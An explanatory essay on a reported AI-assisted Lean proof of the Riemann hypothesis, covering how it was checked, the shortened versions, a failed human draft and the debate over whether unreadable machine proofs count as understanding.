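Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except 1 and themselves. They get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *n*, about one number in every ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *n* for every *n* from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes, 129 more than the true count of 78,498.

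The Riemann hypothesis says that such errors always stay small, meaning that the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The hypothesis implies that the error for the first million numbers is at most about 550. For larger ranges, the permitted error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the range.

The zeta function takes a complex number and returns another, and its zeros are the numbers for which it returns 0. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is that all the "non-obvious" zeros, as the Clay Mathematics Institute calls them, have real part ½. Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to *x*. If the zero's real part is *b*, the ripple grows roughly like *x* to the power *b*, so if the hypothesis is true, every ripple grows roughly like the square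 root of *x*.

### A proof released only as code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments explaining them.

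Alpöge had tried to produce an English version of the proof with Claude. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge wrote that it ran past 250,000 pages and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He never published the draft, so the number of lines of Lean code is a better measure of the proof's length than his page count. He also admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

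Maier outlines the strategy from Alpöge's note. The strategy derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov's method depends on repeated roots. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, even if we count each root as many times as it occurs (3 occurs twice in (*x* − 3)²). If we can build a polynomial of degree 100 in which every point we want to count is a root at least five times over, there are at most 20 such points.

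Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate one with a long chain of "theta lifts". Theta lifting is a known technique for carrying highly symmetrical functions from one group of symmetries to another. A reader of this outline knows roughly what the proof's strategy is, but not why the chain of lifts succeeds.

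### What the checkers confirmed

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person would just write 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), but a formal proof also has to justify the rearrangement from the rules of arithmetic. This makes formal proofs long, but a program can check them without understanding what they are about.

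Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The questions, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), are whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a subtly different one, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker.

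The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. One of the other checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

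The hypothesis is therefore true, and so are the hundreds of results that mathematicians had proved by assuming it. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It doesn't cover every function included in what mathematicians call the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

A Lean check covers only the Lean code, so an English account of the same theorem might describe a different argument. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written and formal versions of a proof about fluids that OpenAI had published in September, and found that they did not correspond. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who tries to explain what the code does will face it.

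### What people had understood by early December

On 23 November Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within ten days of the release, people working with AI had produced several shorter versions of the proof, which McBurnett lists.

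| Version | Who made it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | Alpöge with Claude | About 17 million lines |
| Shortened Lean proof, with a reading guide | Luke Sernau and colleagues with Claude | About 300,000 lines |
| Explanation in prose | Three AI systems directed by Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages |
| Readable account that lists the steps it takes on trust | Jimmie Adriazola with Claude | 73 pages |
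| Outline of the shortened proof | Michael Rubinstein | 45 pages |

The shortened Lean proof is the most important of these, because a computer can check it as strictly as the original. The prose versions are harder to assess, because someone still has to compare them with the code. AI systems drafted much of the prose, so it doesn't show how much any person has understood.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then mathematicians had an outline and a much shorter formal proof, but they were still working out why the argument works.

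For a few hours, it seemed that there might also be a human proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, which *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) described as "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026).

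Mathematicians received the draft, which was written for people to follow, on the same day as a valid proof that nobody could follow. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Unless Masullo can prove that step independently, the draft assumes what it sets out to prove and is not a valid proof.

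### From the four-colour theorem to Navier–Stokes

Mathematicians had faced a milder version of this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any smallest map that needs five colours. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that if a map containing it needed five colours, some smaller map would too. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

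The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was still a proof, since no mathematician had surveyed all of it. A proof is surveyable if a human mathematician can read through and check it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts the dispute and points out that people had devised and understood the strategy, leaving only tedious work to the computer. Haken said in 1978 that the computer could have printed the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Readers could understand why checking the cases was enough without seeing the details of each one.

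OpenAI's proof of September 2026 went further. It shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Some 10,000 AI agents produced the 166-page text and its 616,000 lines of Lean in 88 hours. Gamburd says that the agents assembled the strategy from earlier human work and that, as far as anyone had said publicly, nobody had read all 166 pages.

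Gamburd calls such a proof unread, though people could presumably read it if they tried. He expects AI systems to soon produce proofs that are unreadable, because they are too alien in structure, cover too many cases, or have too many interconnections for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He thinks this is likely, because developers reward these systems when the checker accepts a proof, whether or not a person could follow it.

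The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to fit Gamburd's description, but unreadability is a property of a particular proof, and a theorem whose first proof nobody can read may have another that people can. Sernau and colleagues made the original text about 58 times shorter within days. Gamburd's definition also doesn't distinguish between several obstacles. Someone who lived long enough could work through any number of cases, but more time might not help them understand a truly alien structure.

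The line between unread and unreadable isn't sharp either. On the day of the Riemann release, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He put a human-readable proof about idealised fluids first. A new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force came second, because its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

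### Whether the obstacle is length or kind

Reading the original Lean proof at a minute per line, 40 hours a week, would take about 136 years. Reading the shortened version would take less than two and a half. A person could therefore check every step of a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis well within a career. The shortened version may pack more into each line, but the comparison suggests that most of the original length had little to do with the theorem.

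Nothing in the proof is ineffable in Hofweber's sense. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code, so a reader can trace every new notion in the code back through a finite chain of definitions to ones that people already use. Mathematicians therefore have representational access to the whole argument. But they lack an intuitive grasp of it, and unpacking a definition does not guarantee that they will see its point. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were in a similar position, because they knew the rules of chess but still had to learn what the moves were for.

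Some mathematicians had expected a proof to require a new idea. In March 2026, Tao said he was "pretty sure" the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no sign that the proof required a new kind of mathematics.

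Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, used Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from work with AI. People had found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, and assigned each step of a proof to a field. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest of the five.

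The map is only rough evidence. Zador generated it automatically, sorting whole files by their names and the names of the results inside them, and he sorted two of the five proofs even more crudely. A proof with 17 million lines also has more chances to touch many fields than a shorter one. But Torres reports similar breadth, citing the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

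A proof that draws on many subjects is hard for one person to understand, even if each part is familiar to somebody. Few number theorists have mastered all the subjects that Alpöge's note lists, but specialists could divide the proof among themselves, as physicists did with the discovery of the Higgs boson. The community would then understand every part, but seeing why the parts fit together might still require one person who knew enough about all of them. That person would need years of study, which is a difference of degree rather than a qualitative gap.

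Length and breadth may not be the only obstacles to understanding the proof. Using theta lifts to imitate repeated roots may turn out to be the sort of new connection that Tao had in mind, and Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and McBurnett quotes his view that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". On this view, the proof is long partly because it has to work around a concept that nobody has defined. If so, people lack a concept as well as time, but they could learn it once someone found it, as mathematicians have learned others.

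People can sometimes understand a proof that a machine has found. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had made sense of an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis because it rules out zeros only in a strip further from the central line.

So the fact that a machine found Alpöge's proof does not fully explain the trouble with it. But we can't infer from the experts' success with the weaker hypothesis whether the full one has a short explanation. If specialists had learned all the relevant fields and had a clean proof of readable length, but after years of confirming every step still saw no reason why the theorem was true, that would be good evidence of a difference in kind. After two weeks, nobody can run that test yet.

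### Answers, solutions and digestion

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) deny that AI has solved such problems. In *After Math*, they discuss OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. They argue that a genuine proof must be both, and that a logical proof alone provides an answer to a problem but not a solution.

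The two notions used to go together, because nobody could construct a very complicated valid argument without understanding its main ideas. Now such an argument can exist without anyone understanding its main ideas at all. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, a later article on Alpöge's proof, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof should give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a mathematician can check an ordinary proof alone.

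De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, but it is less clear that this makes the result "empty". Anyone can run a checker on Alpöge's code, and most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have always relied on the few experts who followed the proof. Mathematicians can also use the result without understanding it. Every theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now holds without that assumption, and within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to families of related functions, though its results still depend on three published theorems. If De Toffoli and Duede only want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people understand, the disagreement is partly about terminology. Their more substantial claim is that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, which a checker's verdict does not explain.

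Zador thinks people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. By that standard, the 45-page outline brings mathematicians much closer to understanding than the original code did. But an outline is short because it leaves things out, and the hard part is finding a short argument that still explains why the hypothesis is true.

Whether anyone finds a clearer proof depends partly on what mathematicians reward. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that the profession should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". He called this last task the most valuable part. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini nearly proved in 500 pages that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the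 fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored his argument, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

People may be less likely to work out and explain why a theorem is true if a machine proves it first. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. People work on famous problems partly for the ideas they expect to find on the way, and they may lose interest once the answer is known. An explanation that humans could find might then stay undiscovered because nobody gets credit for looking. The rush to shorten and explain Alpöge's proof suggests that this has not happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but few theorems are as famous, and OpenAI released hundreds of new results in October alone. AI systems can also help explain proofs, but Tao describes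 their record so far as "decidedly mixed" because they tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.
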